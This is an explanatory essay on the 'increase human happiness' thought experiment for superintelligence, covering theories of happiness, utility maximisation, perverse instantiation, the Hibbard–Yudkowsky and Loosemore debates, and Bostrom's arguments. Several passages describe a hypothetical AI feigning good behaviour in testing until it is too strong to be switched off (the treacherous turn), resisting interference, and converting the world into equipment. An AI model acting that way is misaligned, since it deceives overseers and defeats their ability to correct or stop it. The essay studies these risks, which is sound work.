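# Telling a superintelligence to increase human happiness: whether it would go badly wrong, and what the instruction would have to specify

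## The instruction and the meanings of happiness

"Increase human happiness" is a stock example in writing about superintelligence, a hypothetical machine that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every kind of thinking and planning. Philosophers and AI researchers use the example to ask what would happen if people gave such a machine a goal and it pursued that goal with far more power than they have.

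Hardly anyone objects to the goal of increasing human happiness, which is part of the example's appeal. The UN General Assembly's *Happiness* (2011), a resolution on development, calls the pursuit of happiness "a fundamental human goal", and the US Declaration of Independence counts it among the inalienable rights. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill thought the state should aim at the greatest total happiness of everyone in society. Valerie Tiberius and Qiannan Li, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2023), begin by observing that everyone wants to be happy and that most people want those they love to be happy too. In another stock example, a machine ordered to make as many paperclips as possible might do terrible things. One could blame that on the silliness of the order, but one could not explain a bad outcome that way if the order were to increase happiness.

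### Goals, utility functions and proxies

People associate intelligence with cleverness, honesty, modesty and care, and *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) warns against carrying those associations over to machines. AI researchers mostly use the word to mean the capacity to achieve goals, whatever they are, in a wide range of environments. A superintelligence in this sense, with happiness as its goal, would be extremely good at producing whatever its goal counts as happiness, and nothing in the definition makes it stop at a sensible point. The definition also doesn't show that very capable minds would end up with bad goals. That claim needs a separate argument, and people disagree about it.

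In most of this literature a machine's goal takes the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number, higher for better. For each action open to it, the machine takes every state that might result, multiplies its number by its probability, and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

Here *a* is an action, *w* a possible world, P(w | a) the probability of that world if the machine takes the action, and U(w) the number assigned to that world. A machine that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest total. Suppose one plan leads with certainty to a world that scores 60, while another has an even chance of leading to 100 or to 30. The second plan totals 65, so the machine takes it. Things that U leaves out do not affect the choice unless they affect something that U includes. If freedom is left out and has no such effect,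 a world with freedom gets the same score as a world without it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a programmer who has to write a function that assigns utility to possible worlds in proportion to the happiness they contain. Computer languages have no built-in term for happiness. A philosophical paraphrase such as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" does not help, because each of those words also needs a definition, until everything is defined in mathematical operators and memory addresses. The specification is the statement of the goal that a system is actually built or trained to pursue. Bostrom had handwritten code in mind, but developers now train their most capable systems on examples and people's judgments. A specification today may therefore be a training signal that contains no written definition of happiness, and language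 models already use the word competently. This changes where the difficulty arises, but whether it removes the difficulty is disputed.

A specification often relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people really want. Governments that want their citizens to live better watch gross domestic product (GDP), for example, because they can measure it, and in a poor country GDP and living standards may rise together for decades. But GDP also rises when a traffic jam burns extra fuel, and an evening with friends at home adds almost nothing to it. The IISD (2013), a sustainable-development institute, recounts that the General Assembly recognised in the same 2011 resolution that GDP does not adequately reflect people's happiness and well-being. Such a proxy does fairly little damage while people only read it, but it becomes riskier when someone with a great deal of power tries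 to raise the number itself.

### A state of mind or a good life

We can't tell whether a specification of happiness is a proxy or the real thing without knowing what happiness is, and the English word is ambiguous. It often names a state of mind, as when someone says she is so happy it's Friday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) compares this use to that of "depression" or "tranquility", because it describes a person's psychology and leaves open how valuable the condition is. One could say without contradiction that only fools are happy and that they deserve pity for it. The main candidates for this state are pleasure, satisfaction with one's life and a broadly positive emotional condition. Most of the self-described science of happiness studies happiness in this sense.

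In its other sense, "happiness" means a life that goes well for the person living it, which philosophers today usually call well-being. Tiberius and Li give the example of a mother who asks "Are you really happy?" after her child has changed careers or marriages; she is probably asking about more than a mood. Calling a life happy in this sense is a value judgment, so two people who agree on every fact about a life can still disagree about whether it was happy. Someone who thinks well-being is getting what you want would say Genghis Khan had a happy life, while someone who thinks an evil life is a poor one, however successful, would say he did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of well-being into three groups. Hedonists say it consists in the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists say it consists in the satisfaction of desires, and objective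 list theorists say some things, perhaps friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whatever she feels about them.

Confusing the two senses leads to pointless disputes. A psychologist who equates happiness with life satisfaction can still accept that achievement matters to a good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares attacking her definition for leaving achievement out to complaining that an economist's book on banks leaves out rivers. Ordinary speakers, however, do not keep the senses apart. In a 2011 survey that Tiberius and Li describe, Jonathan Phillips, Luke Misenheimer and Joshua Knobe gave people sketches of characters with exactly the same states of mind, who were equally pleased with their lives and enjoyed them equally. Respondents tended to rate the characters who had meaningful projects and relationships as much happier than those who were living badly. If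 that result is right, the everyday word is partly a judgment on how someone lives, and a machine that took its definition from everyday usage would mix the two senses.

### The hedonic and eudaimonic conceptions

Psychologists make a related division. On the hedonic conception, happiness consists in feeling good. Ryan and Deci (2001), in *On Happiness and Human Potentials*, trace this view from Aristippus, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC who thought happiness was the sum of one's pleasant moments, through Bentham to present-day psychology. Bentham counted the smell of a rose, the sense of good health, drunkenness and the exercise of a skill all as pleasures, and thought the only differences that mattered between them were in amounts such as intensity and duration. Today's researchers usually measure something broader called "subjective well-being", which combines life satisfaction,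 the presence of positive mood and the absence of negative mood. The psychologist Ed Diener and his colleagues have defended this approach by arguing that it lets people say for themselves what makes their lives good, while rival approaches leave that to experts. It also provides a target that looks clear. Ryan and Deci describe the aim of hedonic psychology, in words close to the instruction, as "maximizing human happiness".

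The eudaimonic conception, named after *eudaimonia*, the Greek word usually translated as "happiness", holds that happiness consists in living well. For Aristotle, that meant a whole life of activity that expresses reason and virtue, with enough health, money and luck to make the activity possible. A contented couch potato who gets everything he wants would not be happy in this sense. Modern versions differ in the details. Carol Ryff and her colleagues measure autonomy, personal growth, self-acceptance, purpose, mastery and good relationships. Ryan and Deci treat autonomy, competence and relatedness as needs whose fulfilment produces well-being, not as its definition. *A growing concern for meaning* summarises a review by Veronika Huta and Alan Waterman, which found that growth and meaning were the two elements common to all eleven models of eudaimonia it examined.

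*Narcissism and Wellbeing*, a cross-cultural meta-analysis, notes that the two kinds of happiness mostly go together in ordinary lives, though they can diverge. Ryan and Deci report a study by Glen Nix and colleagues in which people who succeeded at a task while feeling pressured to do it came away happy but without vitality, the sense of being alive and energetic that psychologists count as eudaimonic. People who succeeded while feeling that they acted of their own accord had both. This is a modest gap between two feelings in one set of studies, and it offers little evidence about what happens at extremes, but it does show that some ways of raising one kind of happiness leave the other unchanged. A parent or a government rarely has to choose between the two, because the usual means of making people feel better, such as company, health and interesting work, do something for both, but a machine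 that could act on feelings directly would not depend on those means.

Both the hedonic and the eudaimonic conceptions of happiness can be about either a state of mind or a life. A hedonist about well-being holds that pleasure is what makes a life good. The OECD (2025), which advises national statistical offices on how to measure both, defines eudaimonia as "a feeling that one is living well" and has surveys ask whether people find what they do worthwhile. That definition is sensible enough for a survey, since few people feel their lives are meaningful for no reason. It is weaker as a specification for a superintelligence, because someone could have the feeling in full while doing nothing that Aristotle, or she herself before the superintelligence arrived, would have called living well.

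### Three ways to go wrong

Writers warn against the instruction for different reasons. Some worry that the machine would pursue a stand-in for happiness. If happiness is measured by counting smiles, the machine would produce smiles in the easiest way, which could be altering people's faces without necessarily making anyone happier.

Another worry is that the machine would produce a real part of happiness and lose the rest. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a machine that maximises pleasure, and the pleasure is real, but nearly everything people take pleasure in is gone. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for fulfilling a goal as stated in a way that the people who set it would reject, and he applies it to both kinds of case. The IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, pairs two of his examples, "make us smile", which ends in control of the facial muscles, and "make us happy",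 which ends in electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Both illustrate machines following the letter of a goal, but they raise different problems for what to specify, because a better measure of happiness would rule out the frozen smiles and might do nothing about the electrodes.

One worry would remain even if happiness were perfectly defined. Suppose the machine gave everyone a joyful, satisfying and meaningful life by abolishing elections or clearing the last forests, having worked out that people would not mind. Their happiness would lack nothing, but Bostrom mentions justice, freedom, democracy and ecological balance as other things his programmer might have cared about. A function that measured happiness without error would give these weight only so far as they made people happier. Someone who accepts welfarism, the view that only well-being has value, will see no loss here if happiness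 is the same as well-being. But most people probably think forests matter for more than their effect on well-being.

The same scenario can illustrate different worries, depending on what one takes happiness to be. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give anyone who plugged into it a more pleasant life than they would otherwise have, and he thought many people would refuse because they care about being in touch with reality. On a hedonic conception, the person inside is happy but has given up something else for it, while on a eudaimonic conception she has lost part of happiness itself. Tiberius and Li similarly observe that the thought experiment troubles hedonism only if happiness is supposed to be the ultimate end of life, and not if it is one psychological good among several. So two writers can agree that a superintelligence should not plug everyone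 in but disagree about whether the instruction was badly worded or was the wrong instruction.

### "Increase" and "maximise"

Nearly all of these scenarios concern a machine told to maximise happiness, whereas the instruction in the example is to increase it. A machine increases happiness if it leaves people happier than they were, so one that found a cheap cure for chronic back pain and then switched itself off would have succeeded. Maximising happiness means bringing about the happiest world that any available action could produce, and even a very happy world counts as a failure if a happier one was possible. "Increase" is also vaguer, because it leaves unclear how much happiness should rise, from what starting point, and whether the average or the total should rise. The total would rise if the machine merely added more people who were about as happy as everyone else.

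The stronger order, to maximise happiness, entered ethics with the classical utilitarians. According to Tiberius and Li, the ancient Greek and Chinese philosophers asked how a person should live and did not think of happiness as something to maximise. Maximising enters the discussion of machines almost unnoticed, through the utility function. If a programmer makes utility proportional to happiness, more happiness always scores higher, and no level of happiness completes the task. A programmer could instead write a function that stops rising after a modest improvement, though whether that would make the machine's behaviour modest is contested. Conclusions about a maximiser therefore do not automatically apply to a machine told only to increase happiness.

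The literature contains five views of the instruction. Bostrom, like Muehlhauser and Helm, expects a catastrophe if a sufficiently powerful system pursues the goal as written. Critics reply that such an intelligent system would not misunderstand the word "happiness". Some hedonists would welcome a world of pure pleasure, on the old view that nothing can benefit people except insofar as they enjoy it. Others would keep the instruction but define happiness more fully. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment is an obvious starting point. Still others would have the machine learn what people value instead of giving it a definition. The disagreements are largely about whether feeling good is enough to be happy, whether leaving out one component of happiness ruins the rest, and whether a system that understands happiness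 will pursue it.

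## The view that the result would be a catastrophe

The frozen smiles in these scenarios come from a serious proposal. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that people should govern very intelligent machines through emotions because laws would not constrain them. He thought that any law is ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in rules like the ones Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots. A machine that loved people would want them to be happy, and Hibbard thought engineers could build that love in two stages. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex ones as their basic values. People's happiness would reinforce whatever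 the machine had been doing, and their unhappiness would discourage it.

Hibbard also wanted the machine to learn to forecast how happy, healthy and wealthy people would be, much as investors' programs already learned to forecast prices, and to treat those forecasts as values too. He warned against reducing those values to one number such as average human happiness, because the average goes up when unhappy people die. He compared the approach he wanted to that of a mother who values each of her children and attends to whichever one needs it. In outline, his approach is closer to how developers work today than Bostrom's handwritten definition is.

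### What counts as a smile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), attacked the plan on a mailing list. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes his objection that a machine could satisfy such a goal with a euphoric drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Later versions of the objection replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard protested that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would never be fooled by such things. Yudkowsky replied in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*.

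The essay starts with a story about the US Army. Researchers had 200 photographs of woodland, half of them with camouflaged tanks. They trained a neural network on 100 of the photographs, and it then sorted the other 100 perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky says he never found an original source for this, and Muehlhauser and Helm repeat a version in which the weather is reversed, so the story is no evidence about any real network. It still illustrates a sound principle, which is that success on test cases carries a statistical guarantee only for new cases that come from the same source.

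Yudkowsky then counts the possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" sorts each of these images as a yes or a no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. However many labelled examples the engineers supply, an enormous number of concepts will agree with every label and disagree about unlabelled images. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendencies to generalise one way and not another, determines which of these concepts it learns.

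In his toy case, engineers train a system on three smiles, which they label "yes", and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, which they label "no". The system becomes a superintelligence and encounters a fourth smile, two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. One possible rule labels only the four smiles "yes", and another also includes the molecular smiley faces. Both rules fit the training set perfectly, so nothing in it favours the first.

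People see at once that the molecular faces don't count. Yudkowsky thinks this is because they consult their wishes about what the machine should do, which the pictures don't contain. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint. He makes the same point with Terri Schiavo, an American whose life support was the subject of a long legal fight. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether withdrawing her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support with a ruined brain, so the considerations that make her case hard would not affect how anyone labeled the pictures.

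The count of concepts supports the argument less than it seems to. The same count applies to cats, and neural networks recognise new photographs of cats very well, so their inductive biases must be good enough for ordinary photographs. The argument depends on unfamiliar cases, especially things that will exist only once the machine can build them. The count shows that a learned boundary could include molecular faces, but how likely that is depends on how the system learns, which the toy case does not cover.

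Yudkowsky also argues that the instruction would fail even if the machine classified as a smile exactly what Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it has nanotechnology, it can take a human face, wire it into a permanent smile and make copies, each of which is a real smile by Hibbard's standard. One reader commented that the smiles of a few programmers would be a trivial gain next to the copies, so a machine that understood its situation would behave well mainly to keep the programmers from interfering. If that is right, the programmers can learn very little from its good behaviour in testing.

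Hibbard revised his plan in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce whatever resembled a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!" and took the fewest resources to make. He thinks amendments like this will keep failing because they change which signal the machine produces, but it can produce the new signal just as easily without making anyone happy.

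### From "make us smile" to endless bliss

Bostrom shows the same pattern in an example where a programmer amends the order. Told to make people smile, the machine paralyses their facial muscles into beaming grins. According to the IEET's account of the passage, the programmer didn't foresee this because people who hear "make people smile" think of jokes and filter out stranger methods. A machine without those filters compares methods by how well they work, and jokes are a laborious way to get a smile.

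If the programmer forbids direct interference with the facial muscles, the machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls them, and everyone keeps grinning. The ban removes one method but doesn't change what the machine is scored on, so it moves on to the next most efficient method. The programmer could ban that too, but can only ban methods that somebody has thought of.

The programmer now asks for happiness instead of smiles, with the instruction "make us happy", and the machine puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres. It could go further and copy people's minds into computers, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, and replay a short recording of their ecstasy for ever, which Bostrom calls a bliss loop.

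Bostrom thinks rewording won't help because a definition has to end in terms a program can compute. The amendments are in English, and they sound safe because English speakers fill in the rest. For example, the bliss loop satisfies "make us happy" only if a digital copy of a person is still one of "us". The programmer has to settle that in code beforehand, and if she never thinks about it, the answer will depend on code she wrote for other purposes. "Interfere" and "directly" raise the same problem.

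One objection is that a superintelligence would know that nobody wanted this. Bostrom agrees that it might. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he writes, but its final goal is to make us happy, and it would care what the programmers meant only as a means to that goal. It might find out what they meant so that it could pretend to care until it was too strong for them to switch off. Bostrom calls that change of behaviour a treacherous turn. His answer relies on the orthogonality thesis (Bostrom 2012, *The Superintelligent Will*), which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, has objected that this scenario assumes a particular style of AI design that nobody has to adopt. The IEET adds that the treacherous turn creates significant epistemic problems. One is that if a well-behaved machine and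 a machine biding its time look exactly alike, no amount of observed good behaviour could count against Bostrom's fear.

### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate the danger with a story. An unstoppably powerful genie appears and says it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone tells it. They call the genie the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly what people tell it. In one version of the folklore, a golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

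Muehlhauser and Helm's genie has two important properties, superpower and literalness. Superpower means that it can reshape reality so thoroughly that it will use efficient methods nobody expects. Literalness means that it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. They regard common sense as a set of psychological adaptations that humans happen to have and an artificial mind may lack. The danger comes from having both properties together. People already live with literal machines such as thermostats, which can do little worse than make a room stuffy. A genie with superpower that understood people's hopes as well as a good friend does might be extremely good for them.

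Muehlhauser and Helm offer the story as an "intuition pump", a thought experiment for drawing out a judgment, and they concede that they cannot show that every moral theory would fail the test. They have in mind a future system with a utility function over states of the world, which they distinguish from the reinforcement learners of 2012, whose only goal was to maximise expected reward. In the story, the genie is literal by assumption, so the story illustrates what would follow if a real superintelligence were literal but gives no reason to think that one would be.

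### The retreat to "do what I mean"

Arbital's *Happiness maximizer*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment, describes in a single line how conversations about this typically go. Someone proposes that the machine should just make people smile, then responds to objections by changing the goal to pleasure, then happiness, then "true happiness", and finally "do what I mean", with each proposal sounding a little less simple than the last. The entry doesn't explain these steps in detail, but Muehlhauser and Helm supply material for most of them.

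The first possible definition of happiness is pleasure. Some neuroscientists think that sensations are not pleasant in themselves, but become pleasant when small brain regions called hedonic hotspots add a "pleasure gloss" to them. If the specification defines pleasure that way, the machine could apply the maximum gloss to every sensation people have. It might find it simpler to apply the gloss to one sensation that is easy to arrange, such as lying still on the ground. If the programmers define pleasure more broadly, as anything that works as a reward signal, the machine would not need people at all. It could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds and set each one's reward signal to the highest number that mind can hold.

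Happiness could be defined more broadly as people getting what they want, but people's desires often conflict. A machine rewarded for satisfying desires also does better by changing them, for instance by making everyone want only to lie on the ground. Asking it to reduce misery has a worse result, since the surest way to end human suffering is to kill everyone painlessly.

"True happiness" is meant to exclude all this, and to a human listener it does. But the word "true" relies on the listener's own judgment about which cases count, so it conveys nothing to a program without that judgment. The natural next proposal is "do what I mean". This is a different kind of proposal because, instead of satisfying a definition of happiness, the machine has to work out what the speaker intends and be motivated to carry it out.

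Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that people's intentions are as clear as this requires. They cite an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who asked men to choose the more attractive of two photographed women and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Very few noticed. The rest explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected, with remarks such as "I like her smile", even when the woman they had actually chosen looked solemn. If people can be wrong about a choice they made moments ago, they may have no settled view on questions such as whether a digital copy's happiness would count as their own. But choosing a photograph is very different from choosing humanity's future, and people may know their important wishes better than their passing ones.

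### Why one missing value might matter so much

Even if the programmers did far better than this and included nearly everything humans value, Yudkowsky thinks the result could still be close to worthless. *Value is Fragile* (2009) imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. The mind finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time. The bliss loop is the same future, and on this account the missing value is boredom.

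His second case is a mind that has all the feelings people most enjoy but no concern for whether the feelings are about anything. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of those things. The third is the reverse, a machine that makes real discoveries in a universe where nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He claims that more than one of the possible omissions would be fatal, but not that all of them would be. *In Praise of Boredom*, also by Yudkowsky, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

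In a comparison the IEET quotes, he says that dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly does not connect you to someone who is 90 per cent similar to him. The dispute is about whether values behave like phone digits. If the worth of a future were a sum of ten equal parts, losing one would remove a tenth of it, but if it were more like a product, a zero anywhere would make the whole thing zero. Consciousness seems to be a factor in a product, since it is hard to say what good friendship or music would do in a world where nobody felt anything, but it is less obvious that boredom is one.

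Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone would not make a superintelligence get bored. He draws on a standard problem in AI, the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. An efficient maximiser explores for as long as the search is likely to be worthwhile, then repeats the best option it has found. He sees the human desire for a steady supply of novelty for its own sake as one particular product of evolution.

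He says he would be content with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. He claims that such a galaxy is good by standards that people hold, and that a machine without those standards has no reason to produce it. He says a proper defence would draw on about three-quarters of what he had written on the blog, and he gives the conclusion without that defence, so the essay rests mostly on how readers react to three imagined futures. A theorem about what happens when an optimiser's goal omits some features gives the idea firmer support, though only under certain conditions.

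### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the case in exactly this form, but together they are committed to something like the following.

1. A machine can combine great intelligence with almost any final goal. This needs neither a maximiser nor a hand-written goal.
2. The machine pursues its specification as it stands and does not correct it to fit what its makers meant. This is easiest to picture with a hand-written goal, but it doesn't need one, since a trained system could also end up with a fixed goal that nobody intended.
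3. No specification that people know how to produce agrees with what they mean by happiness in every situation a superintelligence could bring about. Bostrom's reason, that definitions must end in computable terms, needs a hand-written goal. Yudkowsky's reason, that examples leave the boundary open, does not.
4. The machine seeks the state of the world that scores highest. This needs a maximiser.
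5. Among the states a superintelligence could reach, the highest-scoring ones lack something without which the rest has little worth. This needs a maximiser too, because a machine that settled for a modest improvement might never go near those states.
6. By the time people see what is happening, they cannot stop it. This needs neither, although a maximiser has more reason to resist them, since their interference would lower its score.

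If all six steps hold, the instruction ends in catastrophe. Only Bostrom's version of one step depends on hand-written goals, so the argument does not fail just because developers have stopped writing goals by hand. It depends much more on the assumption that the machine will maximise happiness, when the instruction was only to increase it. This raises the question of whether the programmers could write a goal that the machine can finish.

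Bostrom thinks limiting the goal is harder than it sounds. Suppose the machine gets a score of 1 if average happiness has risen by one point on a ten-point scale, and 0 otherwise. It cures back pain, runs a survey and becomes 99.99 per cent sure that it has succeeded. If it stops there, its expected utility is 0.9999. If it builds more instruments to check the survey and raises happiness a little further to be safe, it might increase that to 0.99999. The function doesn't penalise using more resources, so the machine carries on. Even with a limited score, it still maximises the probability of success. Bostrom calls the outcome infrastructure profusion, in which a machine converts more and more of the world into equipment for a goal that looked small.

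The programmers could tell the machine to stop at 95 per cent. Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees it would reach 95 per cent by a method that people would find natural. That is true, but it is weaker than the first reply, which gives a reason why the machine would go to extremes rather than only showing that it might. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, lists other ways to discourage huge projects, including short time horizons, risk-averse preferences and goals that take few resources to fulfil. None of these has been proved safe. Still, the argument is much stronger against "maximise happiness" than against the order people would probably give.

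### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly SIAI), restated the danger for modern systems in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that engineers grow these systems rather than craft them. The engineers understand the procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until a network's outputs score well, but they can't tell from those numbers what goal the network has. They don't write the goal in themselves, so they can't point to the line where it went wrong.

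Their main analogy is the human taste for sweet things. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and it produced a liking for sweetness because the sweet foods then available were rich in energy. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. In the same way, a system that developers train to make its users happy might come to pursue something that merely accompanied happy users during training. Once the system had more options, pursuing that thing would no longer make users happy.

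This argument resembles the story of the tanks and the clouds, but the problem is different. In 2008 Yudkowsky described the problem as one of communicating the boundary of a concept like "good" to a machine. On the newer account, a system could understand happiness very well and still not have it as a goal, so language models' ability to discuss happiness fluently does little to answer the concern. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a worse outcome than a bliss loop, which would at least contain some version of what people asked for. They expect the machine to have goals unrelated to human welfare and to use up what people need to live, killing them as a side effect.

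The restated argument moves the difficulty from writing a specification to training a system to adopt one, and it still depends on the system pursuing its goals relentlessly. Evolution is also an imperfect guide to training, because developers can test a system and train it again, whereas no one was monitoring natural selection to adjust it when a taste for sweetness appeared. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that testing and retraining will be enough, because the tests have to take place before the system has the options that would reveal its goal.

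## The view that a superintelligence would not misread the word

Many people who hear about the galaxy of molecular smiley faces think that no machine capable of building it would be foolish enough to do so. Later critics have repeated the version of this objection that Hibbard gave in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006). He wrote that Yudkowsky assumes the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but so unintelligent that it can't tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Hibbard called the two assumptions contradictory and accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

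Hibbard also made the technical objection that Yudkowsky had treated the proposal as if it depended on feed-forward neural networks, one kind of learning program. Hibbard had proposed reinforcement learning, in which a system uses rewards to learn which actions to take. This approach doesn't commit engineers to any one algorithm. He added that even feed-forward networks could learn to tell smileys from faces. They had argued about this by email that June. Yudkowsky said that a critic can always appeal to some other algorithm that avoids the problem in an unspecified way. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky was relying on specific examples and had not demonstrated a general problem.

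Hibbard is surely right that a machine able to control a galaxy could tell a smiley from a face, but the scenario could still happen if the machine's goal gave both the same score. Hibbard himself describes reinforcement learning as separating a system's motives from its means. Engineers might well rule out the smileys by building a good enough recogniser of expressions into the goal, but that wouldn't rule out Yudkowsky's real faces wired into permanent smiles.

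### The nanny and the programmers

Loosemore (2014) developed the charge of contradiction into a longer argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The drip in the title comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in the New Yorker that an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore also quotes Muehlhauser's version, in which a machine told to maximise happiness rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

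In these stories the machine is too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it believes that benevolence could mean forcing people into something they violently reject. Loosemore finds these two descriptions hard to reconcile. Most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed to put everyone in bottles to make them happy, and Loosemore thinks it odd to call a machine superintelligent for proposing the same thing.

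He then imagines the programmers confronting the nanny and reminding it that its reasoning engine can make mistakes and reach conclusions that strongly contradict the evidence. They object to the dopamine drip because, they say, a design error that makes the nanny act against their intentions is a perfect example of such a mistake. Loosemore thinks the story makes sense only if the nanny answers "I don't care."

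Loosemore argues that the nanny could give that answer only if it followed a "doctrine of logical infallibility". A machine that follows the doctrine can still attach probabilities to its conclusions. But once it has reached a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, even when people show it evidence that it did. A superintelligence would know many ways its reasoning could have gone wrong. Its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, its probabilities may be off, and new information may overturn what it believes. It also has to cut searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it stopped. It would therefore know that it was fallible while acting as if it were not, and Loosemore doubts that any coherent intelligence could tolerate this.

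In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version that he posted online in 2015, Loosemore also argues that if the nanny ignores overwhelming evidence of a mistake now, it has probably done so throughout its development, and that such a system could hardly have become superintelligent.

### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken goals

The programmers' speech treats two kinds of mistake as one. Suppose the nanny's goal is to maximise activity in people's pleasure centres, and it predicts that the drip will raise the average from 5 to 9 on some scale. The programmers might have evidence that this prediction is false, perhaps because brains adapt to dopamine and the average would soon fall back to 4. A machine that knows it is fallible has good reason to consider that evidence. But their complaint is that they never wanted it to maximise this quantity. The nanny can believe them,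 and even agree that they made an error when they built it, without changing its estimate of 9, so it can say "I don't care" without claiming to be infallible.

A reader who commented on Loosemore's longer version made the same point with two definitions of benevolence, B001 and B002. The programmers wrote B001 but would have preferred B002. The machine may discover this, but the reader asked why a machine programmed to maximise B001 would then switch to B002. Another reader observed that a wrong ultimate goal, unlike most errors, doesn't cause a system to fail as it develops. This weakens the argument from upbringing. A machine that misjudges the strength of steel learns from its error when its bridges fall, but one with the wrong goal can make accurate predictions and successful plans all the way to superintelligence.

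Loosemore replied that the first reader was repeating the standard story that his essay had already refuted. His impatience was partly justified, because the people who tell these stories sometimes describe the machine as benevolent. If the nanny's goal were benevolence, and the written definition were only its best guess at what benevolence is, people's horror at the drip would be evidence that the guess was wrong. A machine that ignored this evidence would be reasoning badly, as Loosemore says. But his argument doesn't apply to a machine whose goal is the definition itself.

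The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine of the latter sort could still be extremely intelligent. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction and planning, which a machine could have even if its only goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very dim system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

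Bostrom finds support in David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about what people mean by happiness and still have no desire to promote it. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them, or a machine might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that the man could still be superb at planning.

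Loosemore objects to definitions of this kind, and accuses the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter of replacing the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" with a technical one that lets them call a fanatical optimiser intelligent. He may be right about the ordinary word, but a nanny that nobody called intelligent could still plan well enough to get everyone onto the drip. The thesis also concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it answers the charge of contradiction but doesn't show that developers are at all likely to build such a machine.

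### Many weak constraints

Loosemore thinks the frightening stories assume a particular design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. An AI of this kind stores its knowledge and goals as statements built from symbols with clear meanings. It acts to maximise expected utility, so a single badly written goal can misdirect the whole machine.

He prefers a design he calls swarm relaxation, in which a very large number of simple elements, many with no clear meaning of their own, keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many as possible of the weak constraints between them. The system's motives also depend on many weak constraints, so no single statement contains the goal. The drip would fit the constraints that link happiness to pleasure but clash with many others, such as those that link it to friends, to consent and to people not screaming. None of these would be decisive alone, but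 together they could outweigh the pleasure.

Loosemore counts seven billion people as working examples of swarm relaxation, and counts no examples of a logical machine with general intelligence. This is some evidence about how to build intelligence, but it is less reassuring about benevolence, since people have often forced others into things those others violently rejected. In the longer version, he says that nobody has yet built a complete artificial swarm relaxation system. He also told a reader that such systems have no mathematical guarantees of correct behaviour, although he expected them to be more reliable in practice than systems with such guarantees.

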